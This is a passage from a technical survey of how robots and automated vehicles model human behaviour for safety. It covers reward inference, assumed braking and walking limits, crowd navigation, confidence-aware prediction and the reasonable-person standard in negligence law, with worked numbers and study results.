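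Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards were known. The network scored close to the maximum on an earlier test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour. The method requires people to behave the same way when it is used as they did during training, which is hard to ensure for driving if the training takes place in a simulator.

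*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and finds every reward function consistent with those limits. This suits safety work because a robot could plan for all the preferences that remain possible, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

Researchers disagree about how accurate these assumptions must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that a small bias of the worst possible kind can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so better models help. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), including a driving task, treating biased people as noisily rational did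 much more damage than the biases themselves.

A designer can also be wrong about what options a person had. Suppose a driver brakes late instead of changing lanes because a cyclist is beside her. If the robot can't see the cyclist, it may conclude that she doesn't mind near misses. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that mistakes like this can, in the extreme case, lead a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Some of these mistakes are much less harmful than others, so the paper suggests that designers may be able to err deliberately toward those.

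*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes AI systems that preserve people's ability to reach many possible goals without inferring which goals they have. Such a system still needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of model a planner, and it can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

The simplest reply is that a robot that only has to avoid hitting people needs to predict their actions, not explain them. If it knows a driver brakes late, it can leave more room whether she is careless or enjoys the thrill. The theorem does not rule out this kind of prediction, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows the whole policy.

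Real designers know only how people have behaved so far, so explanations of that behaviour become useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has varied so little, that past sales can't show what a large tax cut would do. Economists estimated what buyers wanted and used those estimates to simulate the cut. Millard-Ball similarly assumes that pedestrians will still dislike waiting and fear injury, and works out what they will do once they believe that cars always stop. A model trained only to imitate today's pedestrians would predict that they keep waiting at the kerb.

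## How much human variation the standard should cover

A designer who has chosen a model of how people decide what to do must still decide how many of their possible actions the robot has to guard against. A pedestrian at the kerb will probably wait, but she might step out, and she could even sprint. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces its standard with a similar case, in which a human driver could allow for a pedestrian jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what is reasonably foreseeable from experience.

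### Why a broader model can only shrink the guarantee

Let H be the assumed action set and S the safe region. The states from which the robot can guarantee safety are

G(H) = { x : some robot policy keeps every later state in S, whatever actions from H the person takes }

Adding actions to H can never add states to G(H):

if H ⊆ H′, then G(H′) ⊆ G(H)

From any state in G(H′), the robot has a policy that works against every sequence of actions from H′. Every sequence of actions from H is also a sequence from H′, so the same policy works against those too, and the state belongs to G(H).

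*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the worst-case game described earlier, to compute such states. Giving the person more actions to choose from can make the worst case worse but never better.

Covering a larger set of human behaviours doesn't always restrict the robot further. If the robot already allows for the car ahead braking at 8 m/s², also allowing for 5 m/s² adds no restriction, because the harder braking is the greater threat.

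The result concerns safety guarantees and doesn't show that a broader model of human behaviour would reduce crashes. A robot with a broader model may stop more often, and other drivers may then hit it from behind.

If a designer leaves out of H an action that people do take, the robot may enter states where that action would injure somebody. Including an action that nobody takes makes the robot avoid safe states. Tian and colleagues describe both risks, noting that safety programs that guard against everything a person could physically do intervene so often that the robot makes little progress, but that any model that rules out some of those actions might be wrong.

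The two mistakes also take different amounts of time to notice. A robot whose model is too broad hesitates on its first day and its passengers complain, whereas one whose model is too narrow may run for months without trouble because the human action it leaves out is rare. Inala and colleagues got an early warning only because they tested their tightly tuned shield on real users after its perfect record with simulated people. A company that doesn't run such a test will mostly hear about excessive caution, which could lead its designers to make the model too narrow.

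### What it costs to allow for harder braking

Car-following shows most simply how a broader model of human behaviour can reduce traffic flow. In the earlier example for responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), both cars travel at 20 m/s. If the robot allows for harder braking by the car ahead and nothing else changes, the safe gap d increases. If every car in the lane is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap, 3,600 × 20 / (d + 5) cars pass per hour.

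| Hardest braking assumed | Safe gap | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 57 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 62 m | 1,080 |
| No limit | 82 m | 830 |

Assuming that the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² rather than 6 reduces the lane's capacity by a fifth. Each further increase has a smaller effect, with the first 2 m/s² adding about 8 metres to the gap and the next 2 adding 5. Going beyond 10 m/s² adds at most another 20 metres, which is enough even if the car ahead stops instantly. A robot could therefore guard against an instant stop, but the lane's capacity would be nearly 40% lower than under the 6 m/s² assumption. The loss might be greater, since human drivers would probably move into the 82-metre gaps this requires.

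The danger of assuming too narrow a range of human braking depends on how cautious the rest of the calculation is. Suppose the robot assumes the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and follows at 48 metres, but that car brakes at 10 m/s². If the robot speeds up for a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as the formula allows, it hits the stopped car at about 37 km/h. If it holds its speed during that second instead, it hits at about 14 km/h. If it holds its speed and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops 15 metres behind the car. Cautious assumptions about the robot's own response can therefore make up for an optimistic assumption about the driver ahead, but a designer who reduces both safety margins to shorten the following distance loses that protection.

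### The case for covering all acceptable behaviour

One natural proposal is to cover everything that a responsible person might do, and nothing else. Inala and colleagues come close to this when they describe their ideal as the fewest possible assumptions that still account for every behaviour of a person "acting in a responsible way". The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A robot should be safe for everyone who behaves acceptably around it.
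2. Designers can list the acceptable behaviours, or describe them precisely enough for a program to check.
3. The guarantee may leave out people who behave unacceptably.
4. A robot that covers every acceptable behaviour is still useful enough to be worth having.
5. So the assumed action set should contain all acceptable behaviour and nothing more.

The opening premise is the most attractive because people on a street have not agreed to take part in a robot's operation, and someone who does nothing wrong has a strong claim not to be hurt by it. The premise also protects people with unusual but harmless habits, whom a model of average behaviour might leave out.

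It is unclear whether anyone can list acceptable behaviour. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained for many kinds of task, meet so many combinations of tasks and settings that nobody can specify all the requirements in advance. They add that what people perceive as safe depends on the person and the context. They are mainly concerned with what the robot may do, but specifying what people may do is at least as hard. For example, reaching across a moving robot arm to get a cup might be fine in a kitchen and forbidden in a factory.

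A designer can set a bound, as the factory standard does with walking speed, instead of listing behaviours. One number then covers infinitely many behaviours, but it does not separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. A limit of 1.6 m/s covers a worker who walks into the robot's path for a dare, but not one who runs to catch a falling colleague.

The claim that the guarantee may leave out people who behave unacceptably is the weakest part of the argument. A baby in a pram has no say in whether its father crosses on red, and a passenger may have begged the driver to slow down. A toddler is too young to be responsible for how it behaves. Even for an adult who knowingly breaks a rule to save half a minute, a broken leg is a harsh penalty.

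Designers have to leave some behaviour out, since no turn is safe against a hostile driver. They leave it out because protecting against it would require giving up too much, and that reason applies to blameless people as well. Someone who faints at the kerb and falls in front of a car has done nothing wrong, but no car passing close by at 50 km/h can guarantee her safety.

Protecting people who break the rules might encourage them to do it. Millard-Ball, for example, predicts that pedestrians will step out in front of cautious cars. But the harm he predicts is mostly delay, and a city can fine people for jaywalking without making robots more dangerous to them.

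Whether the loss of usefulness is tolerable depends on the encounter. Most traffic can keep moving even if each car allows for the worst the car ahead might do, but traffic can stop altogether if cars must allow for the worst a person on the pavement might do.

Suppose a pedestrian could reach the car's path T seconds after setting off. The front of the car will not hit her if, whenever she sets off, the car can either stop short of her or get past before she arrives. With a response time ρ and braking b, this requires the car's stopping distance to be no longer than the distance it covers in T seconds:

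vρ + v²/2b ≤ vT, so v ≤ 2b(T − ρ)

Say that she stands 2 metres from the car's path, and that the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². The IEEE companion review described earlier supplies some measured speeds. At 1.5 m/s, one of the averages it found on crosswalks, she needs 1.33 seconds, so the car may pass at up to 36 km/h. At the other average, 1.93 m/s, the limit falls to 23 km/h. At 4 m/s, the fastest jogger in a laboratory, it is zero. (The calculation ignores the time she needs to get up to speed, which would raise all three limits somewhat.)

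Jogging over a crosswalk is acceptable when traffic has to give way. If a robot car had to allow for someone jogging into the road at every kerb, it could not drive down an ordinary shopping street. A designer could have the car allow for this only at crosswalks, where pedestrians are entitled to cross, and treat running out anywhere else as unacceptable. The car could then keep moving, but the standard would not cover children who chase a ball into the road.

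### Acceptable and foreseeable behaviour

Behaviour can be foreseeable without being acceptable. Many places forbid pedestrians to cross against the signal, but people do it every day. RSS lets a car with a green light assume that pedestrians will wait, whereas IEEE 2846 also covers people who cross on red, because its test is how often behaviour occurs. *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) gives the reason for such a test, which is that a vehicle cannot take part in traffic safely and naturally if it relies only on others obeying traffic rules.

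Behaviour can also be acceptable without being foreseeable in this sense. A woman crossing on green might drop her keys and kneel in the road to look for them. She has every right to do so, but it happens so rarely that a study of crosswalks might never record it, and a standard built only on measurable rates could leave it out. The omission may do little harm here, because a car that stops for anything in its way will stop for her too, but it matters more when the rare behaviour is sudden.

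The robot can often cover some unacceptable behaviour without losing much time. Suppose a car approaches a green light at 50 km/h with a pedestrian waiting 2 metres from its path, and the designer wants the car to be safe if the pedestrian walks out at 1.5 m/s. The car must slow to 36 km/h. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², holds that speed for 20 metres and accelerates again at the same rate, it loses about 1.1 seconds. Covering someone who walks at 1.93 m/s would delay it by almost 4 seconds. To cover a runner, it would have to stop at a green light whenever anyone was waiting.

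A designer could reasonably cover brisk walkers here and leave out runners. Both break the same rule, so the reason to treat them differently is how much the designer must give up to protect each, not how acceptable their behaviour is. The designer should still cover walking speeds above 1.5 m/s, because that figure is an average and many people walk faster.

### The frozen robot

In a dense crowd, a cautious robot may calculate that every way forward is unsafe and either stop or make needless evasive manoeuvres, even though people are walking through the same crowd. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this freezing robot problem in 2010.

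The obvious explanation for freezing is uncertainty about where people will go. A simple program predicts that each person will keep the same velocity, give or take some random variation, so the region where the person might be grows with every second. If a robot is unsure of each person's velocity by 0.5 m/s in any direction, then after four seconds each could be anywhere in a circle 4 metres across, and three people walking abreast could block a hall 12 metres wide. Many researchers therefore tried to prevent freezing by making predictions more accurate.

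Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot needs more than accurate predictions of where people will walk. Even if it knows everyone's path in advance, each additional person takes up some of the floor and frees none. The robot's best route can therefore only get worse as the crowd grows, and in a dense enough crowd no free route is left. Uncertainty adds to the problem by spreading each person over more of the floor. Even with perfect predictions, the robot can be forced to go around two or three friends walking shoulder to shoulder, although they would have let it through.

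*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts this argument but still counts growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing. That seems right, because better predictions help in sparse crowds.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman builds this into the predictions. His program starts with a separate prediction for each person and one for the robot, then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

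1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h is roughly the closest that pedestrians come to each other, and α sets how strongly they avoid contact. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two people would be in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. Combinations in which people collide become very improbable, and those in which everyone gives way a little become more likely. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own path in it.

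Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. But his own model also covers less human behaviour than the one it replaces. It assigns a low probability to people walking on as if the robot were not there, which is the behaviour the frozen robot guarded against. Tian and colleagues describe the frozen robot's problem on the road, where a safety program that assumes drivers will ignore the robot stops it from merging in front of them.

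Trautman first tested the idea on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, the planning program received the start and destination of a pedestrian who had crossed a crowd, then planned its own path through. The cooperative planner's paths averaged 370 pixels in length, against 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that did not account for cooperation. The planner without cooperation took paths only about 7% longer than the pedestrians' paths, so it made detours but did not literally freeze. The people in the video could not react to a robot. They had already made room for the pedestrian, so the runs tested whether the planner would predict the opening.

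Trautman, Ma and colleagues later ran a live test in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, reported in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. They sent a robot in a sun hat 6 metres through lunchtime crowds and collected 488 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. An operator stopped the robot when this happened.

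| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, one known destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The noncooperative planner tended to move the robot along the walls to find free space, but the robot did not steer precisely enough for that. Both cooperative planners did better by sending the robot into the crowd, where people made way. All three planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, which is close to shoulder to shoulder.

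Trautman and colleagues also tested a reactive planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision was likely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it froze until the crowd thinned. The researchers conclude that modelling cooperation is important for safe and efficient navigation. The results support this for planners that keep moving, but a designer who cared only about safety would choose the reactive one. Moving through a dense crowd required an operator to step in on about one run in five.

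The operator also had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers say probably affected the crowd. People may have made room for a person with a robot more readily than for a robot alone. Diners at a technical university are presumably younger, fitter and more used to robots than the general public.

Some designers try to avoid freezing without depending so much on other people. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) predict where pedestrians will leave the robot stuck or in the way, and steer it around that zone. They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging indoor scenes. This should work well when there is a way around the crowd, which a full cafeteria may not have.

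### People whom a narrow model leaves out

Making room for a robot requires a person to notice it, guess where it is going and step aside. A toddler may do none of these. A blind person may not notice a quiet robot, and a wheelchair user can't step sideways and has to turn first. Trautman replies that what the robot observes overrides its expectation that people will cooperate. As the robot gets closer to someone who isn't giving way, it comes to predict that she won't, and goes around her. This helps only if the robot still has enough time and space to go around her.

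Slow walkers show that a model needs lower limits on walking speed as well as upper ones. An upper limit is enough when the danger is that someone will reach the robot too soon, but a robot may also rely on people to get out of its way. Suppose a robot waiting to turn across a 7-metre crosswalk plans to arrive just as a pedestrian reaches the far side. At 1.5 m/s, she takes 4.7 seconds. An older man walking at 0.8 m/s would take almost 9 seconds, so after 4.7 seconds he would be in the middle of the road. He may be walking as fast as he can, so requiring people to act rationally or responsibly would not make him faster.

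Children raise the opposite problem. If a child might run at 4 m/s, the formula for passing pedestrians requires nearly 4 metres between the child and the path of a car doing 20 km/h, and nearly 5 metres at 30 km/h, but few pavements are that wide. A child may also not realise that a car needs time to stop, so a model that assumes people plan ahead describes children poorly. The factory standard excludes children with an age limit, which isn't possible on a public street.

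Ragland and colleagues recorded wide variation in the gaps drivers accept, even at a single set of junctions. Suppose a robot with right of way drives towards someone waiting to turn left across its lane. If it assumes that nobody will turn into a gap of 6 seconds, it will be wrong about half the time. Allowing for gaps as short as 3 seconds would cover everyone in that study, but the robot would still be unprepared in a city where drivers habitually turn into gaps of 2.5 seconds.

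Customs can differ about how pedestrians cross as well as about gaps. Some countries fine people for crossing on red and others leave it to their judgement, so a model fitted in one country could badly underestimate how often people cross on red in another.

A probability cut-off makes this worse for small groups. Suppose one in 200 people at a crossing uses a wheelchair, and every wheelchair user enters the road a few metres to one side of the crosswalk, where the kerb is lower. If nobody else does this, it has a probability of 0.5% in data on everyone who crosses there, and a robot that ignores actions with a probability below 1% would ignore it. Wheelchair users always enter there, so the same few people would bear the risk every time they crossed. The overall injury rate might hardly change, so a regulator who looked only at that rate could miss the problem.

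A designer can prevent this by applying the cut-off to each group separately and guarding against any action that is common enough in at least one group. The assumed action set is then the union of the groups' sets. This protects more people, but the union is at least as large as each group's set, so the robot may have to give everyone the room that only a few need.

### Models that differ by person and place

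A robot that can recognise a wheelchair or a small child can partly avoid that drawback by using a broad set for that person and a narrower one for others. The mathematics already allows this. Inala and colleagues note that their backup set can vary over time, and the sets that Leung and colleagues learn from recorded driving vary with the state. In an earlier comparison of safety concepts, Leung and colleagues called context-dependence critical and often overlooked. But the states in their driving data describe only how two cars are positioned and moving, so a nervous learner and a taxi driver in the same situation would get the same set.

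Engineers need local measurements to adjust a model to a place. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method in IEEE 2846 to recorded behaviour. They defined a set of driving scenarios, worked out which features of other people's motion matter for safety in each, and expressed their assumptions as numerical limits on that motion. Repeating this in each city would give local values, but they would still depend on who was recorded. For example, a week of recordings outside a university would provide little information about pedestrians near a retirement home.

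Local data are safer to use for broadening a model of human behaviour than for narrowing it. If recordings show that people in one town often cross on red, adding this behaviour to the assumed action set delays the robot by about a second at each light. Removing it in a town where recordings show that people always wait saves that second, but the model then omits a visitor who crosses on red as she would at home.

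Recognising people also introduces a new source of error, because the robot may mistake a child for a short adult. If it can't tell which is standing at the kerb, the child's set is the better default, because using the adult's set for a child could kill her, while the opposite mistake wastes a few seconds.

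## Widening and narrowing the model as the robot observes a person

A robot that can't recognise what kind of person it has met can still compare her movements with its predictions. It can guard against fewer actions when she moves as the model predicts and more when she doesn't. Fisac and colleagues built this idea, called confidence-aware prediction, into their small drone.

### Beta as confidence in the model

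Beta usually describes how reliably a person picks the best action, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the model explains the observed person's current behaviour. Suppose someone walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model. The model predicts that she will walk straight to her goal, so it explains her path badly. Beta should therefore be low, even though she is perfectly rational.

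The drone keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten candidate values of beta. After each action u, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | β) b(β) / Σ P(u | β′) b(β′)

A value of beta gains probability if it made the observed action more likely than the other values did.

Suppose there are only two candidates, 3 and 0.1, and the drone gives 3 a probability of 95% because the person has walked straight so far. Her goal is 5 metres straight ahead, and she can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. As before, the utility of a step is minus the combined length of the step and the remaining route. She then steps left. The last two columns combine both values of beta into a single prediction, before that step and after it:

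| Next step | At beta 3 | At beta 0.1 | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Left | 0.034 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| Right | 0.034 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| Back | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

A step to the left was about seven times as likely at a beta of 0.1 as at a beta of 3, so the probability of 3 falls to

0.95 × 0.034 / (0.95 × 0.034 + 0.05 × 0.25) = 0.72

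Suppose the drone guards against every step with a probability of at least 5%. At first it guarded only against a step forward, but now it guards against all four possible steps. Predictions for later moments spread further, because each one starts from every position she might have reached by then. A second step to the left would lower the probability of beta 3 to 18%.

If she goes back to walking straight, the probability of beta 3 rises again and the region shrinks. Between observations, the drone also makes the probabilities slightly more equal, so that older actions count for less than recent ones.

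### Tests on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking through three set-ups, 48 walks in all. People walked straight to a goal the drone knew, or had to avoid a coffee spill it didn't know about, or walked in a triangle to two known goals and back to an unknown one. The researchers then replayed each walk in a simulation where the drone had to cross the same space. They compared the updated beta with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

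| Set-up | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unknown spill | Larger with updating than with either fixed value | Shorter with updating |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with updating |

These results favour updating, but the fixed values were deliberate extremes, and a fixed beta of 1 might have done better than either. The recorded people also couldn't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues flew a real drone around a walking person, but only as a demonstration.

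Surprisingly, a beta of 0.05, the more cautious of the fixed values, let the drone come closer to people avoiding the spill than updating beta did. One possible reason is that the drone rejects a position only if the predicted chance of the person being there is above 1%. If she were predicted to be equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the chance of her being in any particular 30-centimetre square would be only 0.7%. If we leave out the margin for the drone's steering errors, it could then fly anywhere.

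The 1% limit on the total risk of a path is also approximate, because the drone saves time by using the highest risk at any single moment instead of the total. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total would be almost 10%. The real risks are not independent, and the drone replans constantly, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation tends to underestimate the risk.

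Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, avoid spreading the probability too thinly by having the robot treat every sufficiently probable action as equally possible and ignore the rest. In their example, the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. In simulation, a robot that relied on the exact probabilities collided with her because its model assigned too little probability to the path between the goals. Their robot avoided her. They repeated the scenario with a small wheeled robot and a real person.

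### Removing improbable actions from the worst case

Tian and colleagues apply model updating to driving, and keep the worst-case game in which the other driver tries to cause a collision. They compute a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the other driver could force a collision within a certain time, however well the robot drives. The robot's planner controls the car until the car reaches the edge of the tube, then a safety monitor takes over and steers away.

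The tube is largest if the other driver could do anything her car can do. Tian and colleagues shrink it with a model in which she either leads, expecting the robot to adapt to her, or follows, adapting to the robot. The monitor uses her recent driving to estimate which role she has taken and how well the model explains her behaviour, which is again measured by beta. It then discards every future trajectory whose probability is 0.001 or less. The most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining trajectories become the limits on what she can do in the game. If she fits neither role, beta falls, almost every trajectory becomes probable enough to keep, and the tube returns to its full size.

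The researchers simulated merges at a roundabout and lane changes on a highway, with 20 encounters in each condition. Some simulated drivers followed the model, some followed it imperfectly, and some were distracted and kept their controls constant whatever the robot did. The monitor took over at these rates:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full tube | Roundabout, restricted tube | Highway, full tube | Highway, restricted tube |
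|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Tian and colleagues define this rate as a number of time steps but discuss it as a percentage, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute values. No condition in the table produced a collision, but 20 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

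Updating beta was essential for safety. With a monitor that estimated only the driver's role, the robot collided with distracted drivers in 25% of roundabout encounters. The model of leading and following accounted for the gain in efficiency. A monitor that kept beta but assumed that drivers ignore the robot had no collisions, yet it took over at a rate of 24.7 even with drivers who followed the original model.

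They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The restricted tube flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the full tube, but it still flagged some, so even the restricted monitor was more cautious than people.

### A predictable person who suddenly turns

The distracted drivers in these tests behaved oddly from the start, so the monitor had time to detect it. A person who behaves predictably for a long time and then deviates is harder to protect.

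The more predictably a person has behaved, the longer a robot takes to detect a change in her behaviour. Suppose a woman has walked along the pavement for so long that the robot assigns a 99.9% probability to a beta of 3, and she then turns left towards the road. With the same numbers as in the earlier example, that probability is still 99% after one step and 92% after two, and it drops below half only after the third. If it had started at 95%, it would have dropped below half after two steps.

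A real robot observes people many times a second, so the delay would be shorter than three steps. Between observations, moving the probabilities closer to equal also helps, because it keeps any of them from getting close to 1. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) evaluates its model using only each vehicle's most recent accelerations, which has a similar effect.

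Even a short delay matters. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 2 metres from a car's path who might walk out at 1.5 m/s, the car could pass at up to 36 km/h. If the car also needs δ seconds to recognise that she has turned, the limit becomes

v ≤ 2b(T − ρ − δ)

A delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the safe speed to 23 km/h, and a delay of half a second lowers it to 14 km/h.

A robot that has narrowed its model may not slow down for a pedestrian. If it drives past at 50 km/h because its model predicts that she will stay on the pavement, it may be unable to avoid her even if it detects her turn instantly. Tian and colleagues' monitor has the same weakness, because the car may already be inside the full tube when the monitor restores it, and no manoeuvre from there is certain to avoid a collision.

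Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, tested a sudden manoeuvre using recorded traffic. Their simulated robot car was approaching a junction at 21 m/s (76 km/h) when a stationary car in the rightmost lane began a U-turn across its path. With updating, the robot detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped safely, but without updating it detected the danger at 10 metres and crashed. In another scene, where a driver ran a stop sign, the distances were 48 and 6 metres, and only the robot with updating avoided a crash.

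These successes depended on how far away the surprise happened. The robot could brake at no more than 10 m/s², so it needed 22 metres to stop, and in the U-turn it had about a second and a half to spare. If the other car had begun to turn when the robot was 20 metres away, the robot could not have stopped before the line, however it updated its model. Nakamura and Bansal also tuned the lowest permitted confidence by hand on the same two scenes.

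*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learns about a person while maintaining a conditional safety guarantee. The robot considers several types of person, each with its own set of possible actions, and temporarily ignores any type whose probability falls below a threshold. The guarantee holds as long as the person never does something that only an ignored type would do. The robot also plans for how its estimates will change, including the possibility that the person deliberately hides her type.

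The researchers simulated 1,000 encounters with someone crossing the road either on foot or on a Segway, a motorised two-wheeler, and set the threshold at 20%. When the condition held, the robot never failed and finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a robot that always guarded against both types. The researchers then broke the condition by letting the person act like a type whose probability was as low as 5%. The learning robot failed in 3.3% of these encounters, while the robot that guarded against both types still never failed. A predictable person who suddenly turns breaks the condition in the same way.

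### What a minimum width would add

A designer can reduce this problem by choosing a minimum set of actions that the robot always guards against, however predictable a person has been. In the example with two values of beta, the designer could cap the probability of beta 3 at 90%. Each sideways step would then keep a probability of about 5.6%, above the 5% cut-off, so the robot would never stop guarding against a turn. Nakamura and Bansal do the reverse by setting a lower limit on confidence, which restricts how wide the predictions can become.

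If the robot always stays in states from which it can guarantee safety against the minimum set of actions, it can keep the person safe when she suddenly takes one of them, without having to detect anything first. It needs to learn about her only to protect her when she acts outside that set.

For the pedestrian on the pavement, the minimum set might include walking into the road at 1.5 m/s. The car would then always pass her at 36 km/h or less, which delayed it by about 1.1 seconds in the earlier example. It could use what it observes to decide whether to allow for running as well.

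The robot could also start with a broad model and narrow it slowly. Bansal and colleagues calculated how long a robot must watch a person to raise its probability that she walks predictably from 10% to 90%. This took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on how revealing her movements were. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 32 to 112 metres in that time, so it would often pass a pedestrian before it had enough evidence to narrow its model.

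### Newer guarantees and tests with people

Some recent methods replace beta with a direct measure of past errors. Conformal prediction draws a region around each predicted position and bases its size on how wrong earlier predictions were. If 95 of the last 100 predictions were within 40 centimetres of where the person went, a circle of about that radius should contain her next position about 95% of the time. This requires no assumption about why people move as they do, but the next situation has to resemble the earlier ones.

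In crowds, *CoCoNav* (2026) resizes its safety regions as it observes new prediction errors. It generates candidate paths separately, then uses the regions to check whether those paths are safe.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that adaptive methods of this kind guarantee accuracy only as a long-run average. A robot whose regions are right 95% of the time can be wrong for three seconds in every minute, and somebody could turn towards it during those seconds. The paper also notes that people react to a robot's plans, so a new plan can invalidate regions based on earlier behaviour. Its method simulates how people would respond to each plan and recalculates the regions from those responses. The guarantee presumably depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

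*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) keeps beta and makes the calculation much faster. The program simulates 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second, so someone walking at normal speed moves only about a centimetre between updates. Computing then adds almost no delay, but the robot still has to see enough of a turn to recognise it.

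Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at up to 1.1 m/s while up to five people walked between changing goals. They report some near-misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They suggest that worst-case reachability methods could strengthen the safety guarantees, but leave this to future work.

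The robot was also too cautious around several people, because their predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore had the program rule out fast movement by anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees space for the robot, but it no longer protects someone who has been standing still and suddenly hurries off.

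## The careful and competent human as a legal standard

The models discussed so far mostly describe the people a robot meets. Courts and regulators also use a human model to judge the robot itself, by comparing it with a careful person in its place. A British statute and United Nations rules now include this comparison for automated vehicles.

### The reasonable person

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. To decide whether somebody was careless, a court compares what they did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances.

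In the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), a tenant stacked hay in a way that made it likely to catch fire, and left it there despite five weeks of warnings. The hay caught fire, and the fire spread to two of his landlord's cottages. His lawyer argued that he was not very intelligent and had followed his own best judgement. The court replied that such a standard would vary as much as the length of people's feet, and held him to the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take, whether or not he was capable of it.

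Courts adjust the comparison for some people. They compare a child with a reasonable child of the same age and experience, and a disabled person with a reasonable person who has the same disability. Anyone who attempts skilled work has to meet the standard of a reasonable professional. But courts make no allowance for poor judgement or mental illness, and in some places a child who drives a car has to drive as well as an adult.

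A driver who follows too closely can be negligent even if most drivers on that road do the same, because the reasonable person is not the average person. The legal scholar Percy Winfield wrote that the reasonable man does not anticipate every kind of folly, but guards against other people's negligence when experience shows it to be common. His standard is close to IEEE 2846's test of what is reasonably foreseeable, so even a careful driver in the robot's place needs an assumed action set.

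### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept somebody on board in case it broke loose. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, and the size of the loss, L. Under his formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

Suppose a driver approaches a parked van that hides part of the pavement. Slowing down would delay her by 4 seconds, which costs her 2p if her time is worth £18 an hour. If she keeps her speed, there is a 1 in 1 million chance that she will hit somebody who steps out, causing a loss of £300,000. The expected loss is 30p, so she should slow down. On an open road where the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is 0.3p, so she does not need to slow down.

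Hand's formula is a form of expected utility that counts other people's losses in full. A driver who rationally pursued only her own interests might count just the fine and the higher insurance premium, and not slow down in either case.

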